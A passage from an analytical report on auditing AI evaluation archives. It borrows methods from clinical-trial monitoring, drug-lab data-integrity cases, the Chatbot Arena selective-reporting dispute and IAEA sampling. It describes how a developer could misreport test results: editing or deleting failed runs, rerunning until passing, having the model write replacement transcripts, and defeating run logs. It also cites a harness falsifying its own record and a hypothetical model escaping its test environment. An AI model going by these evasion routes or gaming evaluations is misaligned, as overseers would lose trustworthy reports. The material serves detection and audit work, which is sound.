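The third revision, E6(R3), is now replacing it. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the principles and the annex on standard trials took effect in the EU on July 23, 2025. A second annex, which covers designs such as decentralised trials, will take effect on January 15, 2027. The FDA (2025) published E6(R3) as final guidance in September 2025. According to the UK government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, amended UK trial regulations that implement its principles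 took full effect on April 28, 2026. Under R3, the extent of data review should be "risk-based, adapted to the individual trial and adjusted based on experience", as quoted in the trade news article *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*. Sponsors also have to justify their approach.

Practice has changed more slowly than the rules. In *Risk-Based Quality Management* (2024), a trade association of companies that run trials for sponsors called the industry's adoption of central monitoring "sporadic and slow".

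### Trials of reduced checking

Researchers have tested reduced monitoring by randomly assigning trial sites to different amounts of it. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports ADAMON, the largest test of risk-based against full checking. The study divided 213 sites in 11 academic trials between two plans. In the extensive plan, monitors verified every entry for every patient. In the reduced plan, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for as few as 20% of patients at sites without noticeable problems. The extensive plan took 2.7 times as many hours on site as the reduced plan.

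Independent auditors who didn't know which plan each site had followed then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation of the trial's rules or of good clinical practice for 64% of patients under the extensive plan and 59% under the reduced plan. Brosteanu and colleagues compared the plans by the logarithm of the odds of a violation, and decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 0.60 under the reduced plan. At the 7% violation rate they had expected, this would have allowed a rise to 12%. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, they estimated a difference of −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Extensive checking could therefore have lowered the violation rate by about eight percentage points at most.

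Many of the violations could not be undone by later checks, such as a missed blood test before the next dose. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blamed needlessly complicated trial rules.

Reduced checking may have missed some serious problems, though. Auditors identified 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Sites under the reduced plan had never reported 50 of their 162 (31%), compared with 23 of 128 (18%) under the extensive plan. Brosteanu and colleagues took this as some evidence that monitoring prompts sites to report missed events, even if late. They excluded the riskiest trials, for which the reduced plan would have been nearly the same as the extensive one.

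ADAMON also provides a rare measurement of how often readers miss problems. Monitors reported consent problems for 432 of 1,402 patients, and auditors who checked the same patients found problems for another 76. The monitors therefore caught about 85% of the cases that either group found. An inspector whose readers caught 85% of hidden failures would need about 7,050 transcripts from the example archive instead of 5,990.

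A second study, OPTIMON, compared a risk-based plan with full checking in 22 research studies. Klatte reports that the researchers assigned 83 sites but could analyse only 68, with 759 participants, because the rest recruited too few. They measured how many participants had no major problem left, after monitoring, in consent, eligibility, reporting of serious adverse events, or assessment of the main outcome. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), a systematic review, combined OPTIMON with ADAMON. The risk of a major or critical problem was 1.03 times as high under risk-based monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. Cochrane was moderately certain that risk-based monitoring is not inferior, but the interval includes a risk up to a third higher.

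Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, tested whether monitors need to visit sites. They ran the study within START, a large trial of HIV treatment. A central office monitored all 196 sites, and site staff checked their own records twice a year. About half of the sites also received an annual visit. The researchers recorded a violation or a late report for 6.4% of participants at visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits probably revealed violations rather than caused them, which would mean that about four in ten went unnoticed at sites without visits.

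Few of these problems were alarming. Consent problems were the most common, and nobody found any fraud. Cochrane judged that none of the missed problems seriously affected patient safety or the validity of the results. The visits cost just over $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional participant with a recorded problem. Wyman Engen and colleagues considered the visits to be of limited value to the trial.

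Cochrane also describes a smaller study, MONITORING, in which staff verified the same records twice, once in full and once for key data only. The two databases differed in about 1.5% of entries, and checking only key data made more work for the data managers. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) based the conclusion in their title, *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, on an exploratory analysis of one trial, and published a correction in March 2026. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, rates the evidence as stronger for some kinds of monitoring, such as central statistical monitoring, than for others.

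### Central statistical monitoring

In central statistical monitoring, the sponsor's statisticians compare data from different sites without visiting them. Patients at one site should resemble patients at the others, apart from chance and real local differences. If a site stands out, its staff may have misunderstood the instructions, used a faulty instrument or invented patients. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 papers on the methods.

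One check is for digit preference. If the last digits of a measurement should be evenly spread, about 10 in every 100 readings will end in zero. If 40 do, someone has probably been rounding or guessing. Statisticians also check variance, because people who invent repeated measurements tend to make them too similar, and correlations, because invented heights and weights can each be believable but not go together. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, added checks for implausible dates, such as visits on public holidays, and tested their programs on data that included planted errors and fake patients.

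Data can also be suspiciously complete. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an observational study of an antibiotic, treated low numbers of missing values and adverse events as warning signs. It also checked for several patients enrolled on the same day or with the same pattern of follow-up visits.

A large trial allows hundreds of such tests, and many will give an odd result by chance. Each test produces a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site were really like the others. With 838 tests, an honest site would have about 42 *p*-values below 0.05. Statisticians therefore combine them into one figure for each site. In the simplified version that Fronc and colleagues give, the figure for site *i* is a weighted geometric mean:

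*P*ᵢ = exp( Σⱼ *w*ⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ )

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the *p*-value of test *j* at site *i*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test. Tests that largely duplicate each other get less weight. If a site had three equally weighted *p*-values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001, their ordinary average would be 0.17, but their geometric mean would be 0.017, because the geometric mean is more sensitive to a few very small values. The full method then uses resampling to calculate how unusual such a geometric mean would be.

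### Tests on known fraud

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, applied this method to a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s. It had 7,040 patients at 60 sites. One site had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real people with the disease but never received the trial's drugs. The site had sent in blood samples mixed from a few individuals. The analysts didn't know which site was fraudulent or what it had done.

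They ran 838 tests on each site and flagged five sites. The fraudulent site ranked second. It had reported no minor adverse events, and its patients' pulse rates, blood pressures and laboratory results varied far too little. The top-ranked site had no fraud and stood out because its patients were older and sicker. The other three had odd data that would have justified a closer look, but no confirmed fraud. Judged only on detecting fraud, the method caught the one known case and raised false alarms at four of the other 59 sites, or 7%.

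De Viron and colleagues added the data in date order and showed that the method could have flagged the site in May 1991, with only a quarter of its data. The trial's own team began a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single case, the analysts worked with cleaned data, and several of them work for CluePoints, which sells this kind of software.

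Results from other methods depend heavily on their settings. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* reviews a procedure by van den Bor and colleagues, who looked for the same fraudulent site using only patients' data from the start of the trial. With some settings, they flagged it every time with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The median false-alarm rate was below 10% in all the scenarios. Wu and Carlsson, working on another trial with fabricated data, used one method that achieved at least 98% sensitivity (the share of bad cases caught) and 98% specificity (the share of good cases cleared) in one scenario. But nobody knew whether 15 of the 17 sites were honest. An inspector with a new archive also wouldn't know which settings would work best.

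Methods that examine individual patients can also create a lot of work. According to Fronc and colleagues, one team was left with 5% to 22.5% of patients to investigate. The same shares of the example archive would be 100,000 to 450,000 transcripts.

All these methods detect differences between sites, so they can miss a fault that affects most sites. De Viron and colleagues warn that their method may miss contamination that affects more than 20% of the data, such as a misunderstanding shared by every site. If a developer used one faulty grader for all 40 suites, no suite would stand out.

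### How well warning signs predict problems

Sponsors use central data to decide which sites to visit. Stenning and colleagues tested this approach in TEMPER, a study within three cancer trials. The trial teams scored sites on triggers such as missing forms, unanswered queries and unusual rates of serious adverse events. Monitors then made 42 pairs of visits, each to a high-scoring site and a similar low-scoring one. They found a previously unknown major or critical problem on 88% of visits to high-scoring sites and 81% of visits to low-scoring ones.

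Many of the problems were failures to get patients to sign a new consent form after minor changes to the information about side effects. Before anyone saw the results, a review committee had recommended a second analysis that excluded these failures. The triggers evidently contained some information, since 86% of the sites they flagged had a serious problem in this second analysis, but so did 60% of the sites that looked fine.

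Statistical scores did better in a small comparison reported in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015). A senior monitor visited 12 sites with high scores and found problems at 11. The monitor also visited nine other sites, including low-scoring ones that the national teams suspected of having problems, and found problems at only two. Many of the findings were minor signs of sloppy practice, so the comparison provides little evidence about serious faults.

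### Choosing transcripts for closer reading

An inspector of AI evaluations could treat groups of transcripts as sites. The groups need to be comparable, because results can differ between suites for good reasons, as they did at the site with older patients. A suite of difficult attacks should produce more failures than a suite of routine requests. The inspector would learn more by comparing transcripts within one suite, grouped by grader or by the date the developer ran them.

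Suppose the developer randomly divided the 50,000 transcripts of a suite in the example archive equally between two versions of a grader, and 25 failures were recorded. If all 25 came from one version, the inspector should read transcripts scored by the other, because chance would produce such a split only about once in 17 million suites. A split of 20 to 5 would also be suspicious, with a *p*-value of 0.004. But the inspector has to allow for the number of comparisons, because testing 40 suites at the 5% level would flag two on average even if every grader worked perfectly.

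Pass-or-fail scores are of little use for smaller groups when failures are so rare. A day's batch of 1,000 transcripts would have 0.5 recorded failures on average, so a batch with none is unremarkable. De Viron and colleagues found continuous measurements more informative than yes-or-no ones. For transcripts, continuous measurements could include text length, running time, and the number of commands and tokens. A sudden change in any of them might mean that someone changed the test settings, as happened with Gray Swan's mislabelled runs.

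Some transcripts deserve closer reading regardless of the statistics. An inspector might choose the first batches after a grader update, transcripts whose scores the developer later changed, and suites that require difficult grading judgements. ADAMON's monitors likewise chose their key data according to what could go wrong in each trial.

### Signs of edited or duplicated transcripts

Several signs of invented patients have plausible equivalents in transcripts, though each can also have an innocent cause.

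| Warning sign in a trial | Possible equivalent in transcripts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several patients with the same pattern of visits | Long identical passages in runs that should be independent | The software reused a stored answer |
| Measurements that vary too little | Repeated attempts at a task with almost the same length and steps | The task has one obvious solution |
| Hardly any missing values | Hardly any crashes or unfinished runs | The developer removed them before handing over the archive |
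| Visits on impossible dates | Files altered after grading, or runs dated when the test system was off | The developer converted the files to a new format |
| Measurements that don't go together | A token count that doesn't match the length of the text | The developer removed the model's reasoning |

Checking for digit preference is less promising, because software records most of the numbers in a transcript, but it might help with scores that people enter by hand.

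The detection and false-alarm rates from trials may not hold for transcripts. An inspector could measure the rates for transcripts by planting edited and duplicated ones in a copy of an archive and counting how many the checks flag.

Comparing groups would be a poor way to detect scattered edits. The fraudulent stroke site supplied about 6% of the trial's patients, and its data were unusual in many ways at once. A developer who changed 1,000 failures into passes would alter only one transcript in 2,000. If the edits were spread evenly, each suite of 50,000 would contain 25, too few to noticeably shift its average length or running time. Searching for duplicated passages and mismatched token counts is more useful because a computer can check each file separately.

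Skilled fabrication may leave no such signs. De Viron and colleagues cite evidence that people find it extremely hard to invent plausible data, but a developer could have the tested model write a replacement transcript. The developer could also rerun a failed test until the model passed and keep only the pass. That transcript would be genuine, so an inspector would need a record of every run to discover the missing failures.

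### Why part of the sample must be random

An inspector can't generalize from targeted reading to the whole archive. In TEMPER, 86% of high-scoring sites had a serious problem, compared with 60% of low-scoring sites, so someone who generalized from the high-scoring sites alone would have overestimated how common serious problems were.

Suppose an inspector reads 2,000 transcripts from suspicious batches and finds 40 hidden failures, a rate of 2%. Those 40 might be the only ones in the archive, so the inspector can't apply that rate to all two million transcripts. Doing so would give 40,000 hidden failures, 40 times the tolerable number. If the inspector found none, the unread transcripts could still contain enough hidden failures to make the claim false, as in the earlier scanner example.

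An inspector can project a sample's results to all the transcripts only if each transcript had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighted sampling, as in financial audits, meets this condition and still favours suspicious transcripts. A simpler solution is to take one random sample and a separate sample of suspicious transcripts, and use only the random one to test the developer's claim.

With time to read 8,000 transcripts, an inspector could draw 5,990 at random from the whole archive and take the other 2,010 from batches that look suspicious. The random sample would test the developer's claim as before, and the targeted sample would help find smaller clusters of failures. If a grader had wrongly passed 200 failures in one batch of 2,000 transcripts, the random sample would have only a 45% chance of including any of them. Reading 30 random transcripts from that batch would give the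 inspector a 96% chance of finding at least one, and the targeted sample is large enough to read 30 from each of 67 batches.

The inspector has to draw the random sample from the whole archive, including suspicious batches that the targeted sample already covered. Otherwise, the random sample would not represent the archive. ADAMON's results support using a sample to estimate how common problems are. Monitors reported problems for 64% of the patients they examined under the reduced plan, and for 62% under the extensive plan, in which they examined nearly every patient.

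Reading a random sample of transcripts also tests the inspector's ideas about where the risks are. If most of the discrepancies in the sample come from batches that had looked safe, the warning signs are not working, and the inspector should choose the next targeted transcripts differently.

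## Test runs left out of the record: drug laboratories and AI leaderboards

An inspector can't find omitted runs by sampling the archive, and auditors have the same problem with company accounts. The PCAOB tells auditors, in paragraph .17 of its sampling standard, to sample from a source that includes the missing items. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded debts to suppliers by examining the company's later payments, and for unrecorded sales by starting from the shipping documents and checking that each shipment has a matching sale.

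Suppose the developer of the example archive ran 2,001,000 tests and deleted the transcripts of 1,000 failures. The remaining two million transcripts contain 1,000 recorded failures, and every score is correct. An inspector will find no discrepancies, whether they read 5,990 transcripts or spend 170 years reading them all. The true failure rate is 0.09995%, twice the recorded rate, so the developer's claim of at most 0.1% is still barely true. With two more deleted failures the claim would be false, and with 100,000 more the true rate would be about 4.9%, but the inspector would be reading the same archive.

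A complete run log would make those 1,000 failures easy to find. A random sample of 5,990 log entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one run with no transcript, and a computer could check all 2,001,000 entries anyway. But the inspector would need a log that the developer hasn't also edited, and that is difficult to get.

### Trial injections in drug laboratories

Drug makers have to test each batch before they sell it. In one common test, a chemist dissolves a tablet and injects some of the liquid into an instrument that separates the ingredients. The instrument produces a chart called a chromatogram, which software uses to calculate how much of the drug the tablet contained. If the result is outside the permitted range, the laboratory is supposed to investigate. But it's easier to inject the sample again, or try another tablet, until something passes, which the FDA calls "testing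 into compliance". The passing result may be accurate, so an auditor who compares reported results with their chromatograms may find nothing wrong.

FDA inspectors found a large case in 2005 at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey. In its list of findings, the FDA (2005) compared the original results with the ones Able reported. The table gives a few of these pairs, as percentages of the intended amount.

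| Product | What the chemist measured | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitroglycerin tablets | Drug content | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Atenolol tablets | Drug released by one tablet | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen tablets | Propoxyphene in one sample of the mixture | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Methylphenidate tablets | Drug content | 90.0% | 98.4% |

Able's electronic data files contained the failing results that were missing from its laboratory notebooks. According to Chromatography Online, the inspectors identified the repeated tests by going through each batch's audit trail, a computer-generated, time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted each file. Able's analysts had also swapped vials and altered sample weights until a result passed. In one case, someone had cut and pasted the headings of chromatograms so that a reviewer would see an unbroken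 sequence of injections.

Able recalled all 3,184 of its batches and withdrew at least five drug applications. In *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, the U.S. Department of Justice charged one of Able's quality control managers with conspiring between about 1999 and May 2005 to hide failing results from the FDA.

Laboratories still do this. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of Ava Inc., a drug maker in Illinois. Ava's analysts made what they called trial injections, using samples of the actual product. One of these gave a result above the permitted range. After a second trial, the analyst repeated the test from another position in the instrument, got a passing result and reported only that one. In another case both results passed, and the analyst reported the better one. Ava said trial injections were meant to check the condition of the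 equipment, and one of its written procedures required them. The FDA replied that the company had generally reported the trials that passed and disregarded the others.

The inspectors found the trials by comparing several incomplete records. Some chromatograms were still in the instrument's files, and some deleted test sequences were in the computer's recycle bin. For trials whose chromatograms nobody had saved, a two-year activity log listed each time the instrument had run a sample from the trial position. A different instrument's audit trail showed no activity for eight days in September 2025, even though the daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs during that time.

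A similar case followed in July 2026, when the FDA published a letter to the Indian manufacturer Shimoga Chemicals about unreported injections (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure*).

### The rule on complete data

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what a laboratory has to keep. The record must include passing, failing and suspect results, and even obvious errors. A laboratory can leave a result out of its decision about a batch if it documents a sound scientific reason, but the result stays in the record along with the explanation. Software should save the data after every injection, including aborted ones, instead of waiting for the end of a series. Whoever reviews the results should also review the audit trail. The power to alter files and settings should belong to people who aren't responsible for the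 results. (Ava's analysts had administrator rights and shared a password.)

These rules would work well for AI evaluations. A run that crashes resembles an aborted injection, and it should stay on the list even if the developer has a good reason not to count it. A debugging run, which a developer makes to check the test software, resembles a trial injection. The FDA says a laboratory checking its equipment should use a reference standard or, failing that, a well-characterized sample from a different batch. A developer could likewise debug with tasks that aren't in the reported suite, so that nobody could relabel a bad official run as debugging or a lucky debugging run as official.

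### The best of many runs

AI developers can repeat a test far more cheaply than chemists can. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model at once and published only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for vision, Meta had 43.

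Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will tend to be too high. Each score is the model's true score plus some chance error, and a developer who picks the highest score will tend to pick one whose error is positive. The standard error measures the typical size of these errors. If they follow a normal distribution, the average excess, measured in standard errors, depends only on the number of runs. *Expected values of normal order statistics* tabulates these averages.

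| Equal runs to choose from | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points | Chance that the 95% interval lies entirely above the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 50% |

The column of Arena points assumes a standard error of 11 points. That figure comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with 95% confidence intervals of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

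Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also said that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores didn't really differ. It objected to a simulation in which choosing among 10 variants added about 100 points, because the researchers had picked the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. By Arena's analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes come in.

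Arena is right about the identical copies. Two such scores would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary luck. But luck was enough to move a model past four rivals, and a developer who could withhold the lower score would have benefited. Arena is also right that the simulation is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give its result as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated variants also differed in quality, and choosing a better variant misleads nobody if the developer then releases it, though Singh and colleagues say there was no guarantee that the developer would. Arena's 11 points would fit the normal-distribution calculation for luck alone if the standard error were about 5 points, which is plausible with more votes.

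Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every submitted score permanently and to limit private testing to, for example, three variants at a time. With the limit alone, the selected score would still be too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors, but if every score were public, readers could allow for the selection themselves. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. A failure rate in a system card gets no new votes, but an inspector could achieve something similar by rerunning the test on the chosen model and counting only the new result.

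### Selective reruns in the example archive

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.12%, so the developer's claim of at most 0.1% is false. Each suite of 50,000 runs would then have 60 failures on average, with a standard error of about 8. If the developer ran each suite ten times and kept the run with the fewest failures, the archive would average about 48 failures per suite, a rate of 0.097%, and the claim would look true. Keeping the best of ten complete archives would lower the rate only to about 0.116%, because good luck in some suites would mostly cancel out bad luck in others.

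Rerunning only the failures would take even fewer runs. At a true rate of 0.12%, two million runs would produce about 2,400 failures. If failures occur by chance rather than on particular tasks, the developer could rerun 1,400 of those tests, keep the second result each time, and end up with about 1,000 failures, as in the example archive. The record would be deceptive even though all two million transcripts in it were genuine and correctly scored.

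### Matching transcripts to a run log

To find those 1,400 runs, an inspector needs a run log in which every run has its own identifier. A computer can then compare the log with the archive and list any log entries with no transcript, which may be omissions, and any transcripts with no log entry, which may be fabrications. The comparison has to check each run individually, because the extra runs equal only 0.07% of the archive and a computing bill that agreed with the archive to within 1% wouldn't reveal them.

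Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that confirming an agent's log is complete requires a separate record, not written by the agent, kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through. Zhao's example is a company's mail gateway, which logs each outgoing email regardless of what the agent logs. For test runs, the obvious place to keep this record is the server that runs the model, because even a test started outside the usual job scheduler has to use the model.

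Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as crashes. If the developer can't explain a mismatch, the inspector should count it as a failure, as with unreadable transcripts. If 100 runs remained unexplained, the tolerable discrepancy in the example archive would fall from 1,000 to 900, and the sample would grow from 5,990 transcripts to about 6,660.

Parts of a transcript can also go missing. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records written by harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejects any reply that calls several tools at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. The omissions were unintentional, and the transcripts looked complete.

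Careful reading does little to reveal such gaps. In one test, Dai and colleagues asked a language model whether records were faithful. It flagged 7 of 14 that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. They had much more success when they kept a second record, outside the harness, of the messages between harness and model. Software that compared the two caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about 70,000 false alarms in an archive of two million records. Someone would have to investigate those alarms before treating them as evidence.

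A developer that tests its own model on its own computers may control the scheduler, the model server and the billing records. It could delete a run from all three, label it as ordinary research, or run another copy of the model on machines the inspector doesn't know about. Zhao accepts that no log can rule out a run that bypassed every recorded path. The check is stronger when different companies keep the records. If an outside firm such as Gray Swan tests a model through the developer's servers, both companies can log every request, and neither can delete a request from its own log without creating a mismatch with the other's.

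### Numbered runs

Numbering is an older way for laboratories to make missing records visible. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, and says laboratories using numbered forms should account for each one. At Able, inspectors found large, unexplained gaps in the numbers of the notebooks the company had issued.

A test system can assign each run the next number in a series as the run starts, before anyone knows the result. If the archive goes from run 1,204,376 to run 1,204,378, the inspector can ask for the missing run without needing a second log. The system must never reuse a number, or a rerun could replace the original. The inspector also needs to know the last number issued, because a developer who deletes the final 5,000 runs of a series leaves no gap in the remaining numbers.

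Numbering the runs is a good way to expose carelessness and deletions by staff who can't change the counter. But a developer who controls the counter could renumber the remaining runs after a deletion, or start some runs without numbers.

### Tamper-evident logs

Renumbering is harder if each log entry contains a hash of the entry before it. In such a hash chain, anyone who alters or removes an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next one. But someone can cut off the latest entries without breaking any link. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its chain still passes verification when the latest entries are missing or the log is empty. A developer with the only copy could also edit the log and recompute every hash.

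To prevent this, someone outside the company has to hold earlier hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends an append-only log built on a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then keeps combining the hashes in pairs until a single top hash represents the whole log. An outsider who has an old top hash and the new one can use a short calculation to confirm, without seeing the entries' contents, that the old entries are all still there, unchanged and in the same order.

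Election officials use hashes to lock their records before they draw a sample. A developer would have to start much earlier, while the tests were still running. If it sent the inspector a new top hash every hour, it would have at most an hour to remove a bad run from the log, rather than the whole testing period it would have if it sent only one hash at the end.

These logs can't show a run that nobody entered. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by making a harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the record after the harness wrote it. They also found that none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

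### Registering runs in advance

If a developer has to disclose a list of its tests before running them, an outsider can ask what happened to each one. Antidepressant research shows how much such a list can reveal. Companies must register trials with the FDA if they intend to use them to get a drug approved, so the agency has results that never appeared in a journal. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles.

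The companies had left 23 of the 74 trials (31%) unpublished, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published ones presented the result as positive. Sampling more articles could not have corrected this bias, since even someone who read all of them would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive.

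Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published in journals with conclusions that matched the FDA's, but only seven of the 15 negative trials were (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). New laws and journal policies on registration and reporting came in between the two groups of drugs, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement they caused.

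A register also has to record what the researchers plan to measure. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* examined 105 antidepressant trials and found ten negative trials that were published as positive, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or promoted a secondary outcome to the main one. An AI developer could do the same by changing its definition of a failure after seeing the results. The entry for a test should therefore state the model version, the suite, the grader, the number of runs and the figure the developer will report.

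Registration isn't yet normal in AI research. Conferences and journals in the field did not require it when *Reproducibility* (2025) appeared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register the kinds of harm they will test for, the failure rates they want to detect, their sampling method and their decision criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on evaluations, covers whether a public, time-stamped plan existed before anyone built the test.

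*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones, because expense used to discourage researchers from repeating an experiment until they liked the result. The paper is responding to some critics who think registration is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. The low cost also makes registration easy to abuse, because a researcher can run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. On the paper's proposed form, researchers therefore report which models and how many versions of the prompt they tried beforehand. Unless a run log is available to check their answers, the form relies on their honesty.

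*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids the problem by registering tests of models that don't exist yet. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, registered the full plan on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. A regulator could set the tests for a developer's next model before training begins. Nobody could have run the tests on that model by then, but the developer could still practise them on it before the official run.

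A public register would stop a developer from filing ten plans and mentioning only the one that worked, because the other nine would remain visible. But the developer could still run tests it never registered. Drug companies would find this difficult, since a trial involves hundreds of patients and their doctors. An AI developer can run a test in private in a few minutes, so an inspector would still have to compare the register with the model server's log.

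## Nuclear safeguards inspections

A developer that wants to hide failures can falsify scores in the archive or keep runs out of it. A government that wants material for a nuclear weapon can similarly take plutonium from a declared store without changing the records, or make plutonium at an undeclared site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for both, and it designs its samples on the assumption that the inspected party may be cheating.

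Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Safeguards covered 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Sampling helps only with declared material. After undeclared material and activities came to light in some states, the IAEA began checking in the 1990s whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and a new protocol in 1997 gave inspectors access to more places. Checking for completeness is the nuclear counterpart of searching for evaluation runs that a developer omitted.

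### From a significant quantity to a sample size

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a list of every item in its inventory, such as a can of powder or a fuel assembly, with the amount of material in each. Inspectors check the list against the state's report to the agency. They then group similar items into strata and draw a random sample from each stratum.

The size of the sample depends on the significant quantity, which IAEA (2022) defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in processing. Like the tolerable discrepancy in the example archive, the significant quantity sets how large a loss inspectors need to detect, so they don't have to find every missing gram.

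Suppose a store holds 400 cans, each declared to contain 0.5 kg of plutonium. To get 8 kg, the operator has to empty 16 of them. With the detection formula from the first section, and a 10% chance of missing all 16, the sample is

*n* = 400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/16)) = 53.6

which rounds up to 54 cans. The agency commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. The table gives the sample at each level for stores of 400 cans with different contents.

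| Plutonium in each can | Cans to empty for 8 kg | Sample for 20% | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 6 | 17 | 54 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 22 | 64 | 176 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 80 | 200 | 360 |

Some AI safety claims resemble the bottom row. If a developer claims that its model never broke out of the test environment in two million runs, a single hidden escape makes the claim false. An inspector would have to read 1.9 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it.

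A 20% chance of detection is low, but the agency also uses seals and cameras, and its inspectors return. If 16 cans stayed empty through five inspections, each using a new random sample with a 20% chance of detection, the inspectors would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. An inspector who sees a developer's archive only once can't rely on repeat inspections.

The formula assumes that every can in the stratum holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the contents vary and the operator empties as few items as possible. In the store averaging 0.5 kg per can, ten cans might hold 0.8 kg each, enough to supply the whole 8 kg. A sample of 54 would have only a 77% chance of including any of them. The same problem arises with a weighted harm score, so the inspector should work out the smallest number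 of wrong scores that could make the claim false, starting with the most heavily weighted transcripts, and base the sample size on that number.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

An operator could remove only part of the material in a can. The IAEA calls it a gross defect if all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, a partial defect if a substantial fraction remains, and a bias defect if only a little is gone. A quick radiation check may expose an empty can but miss one that is three-quarters full, so inspectors have to measure the quantity of plutonium to find the second kind. To detect a very small loss, they may have to weigh the can and send a sample to a laboratory.

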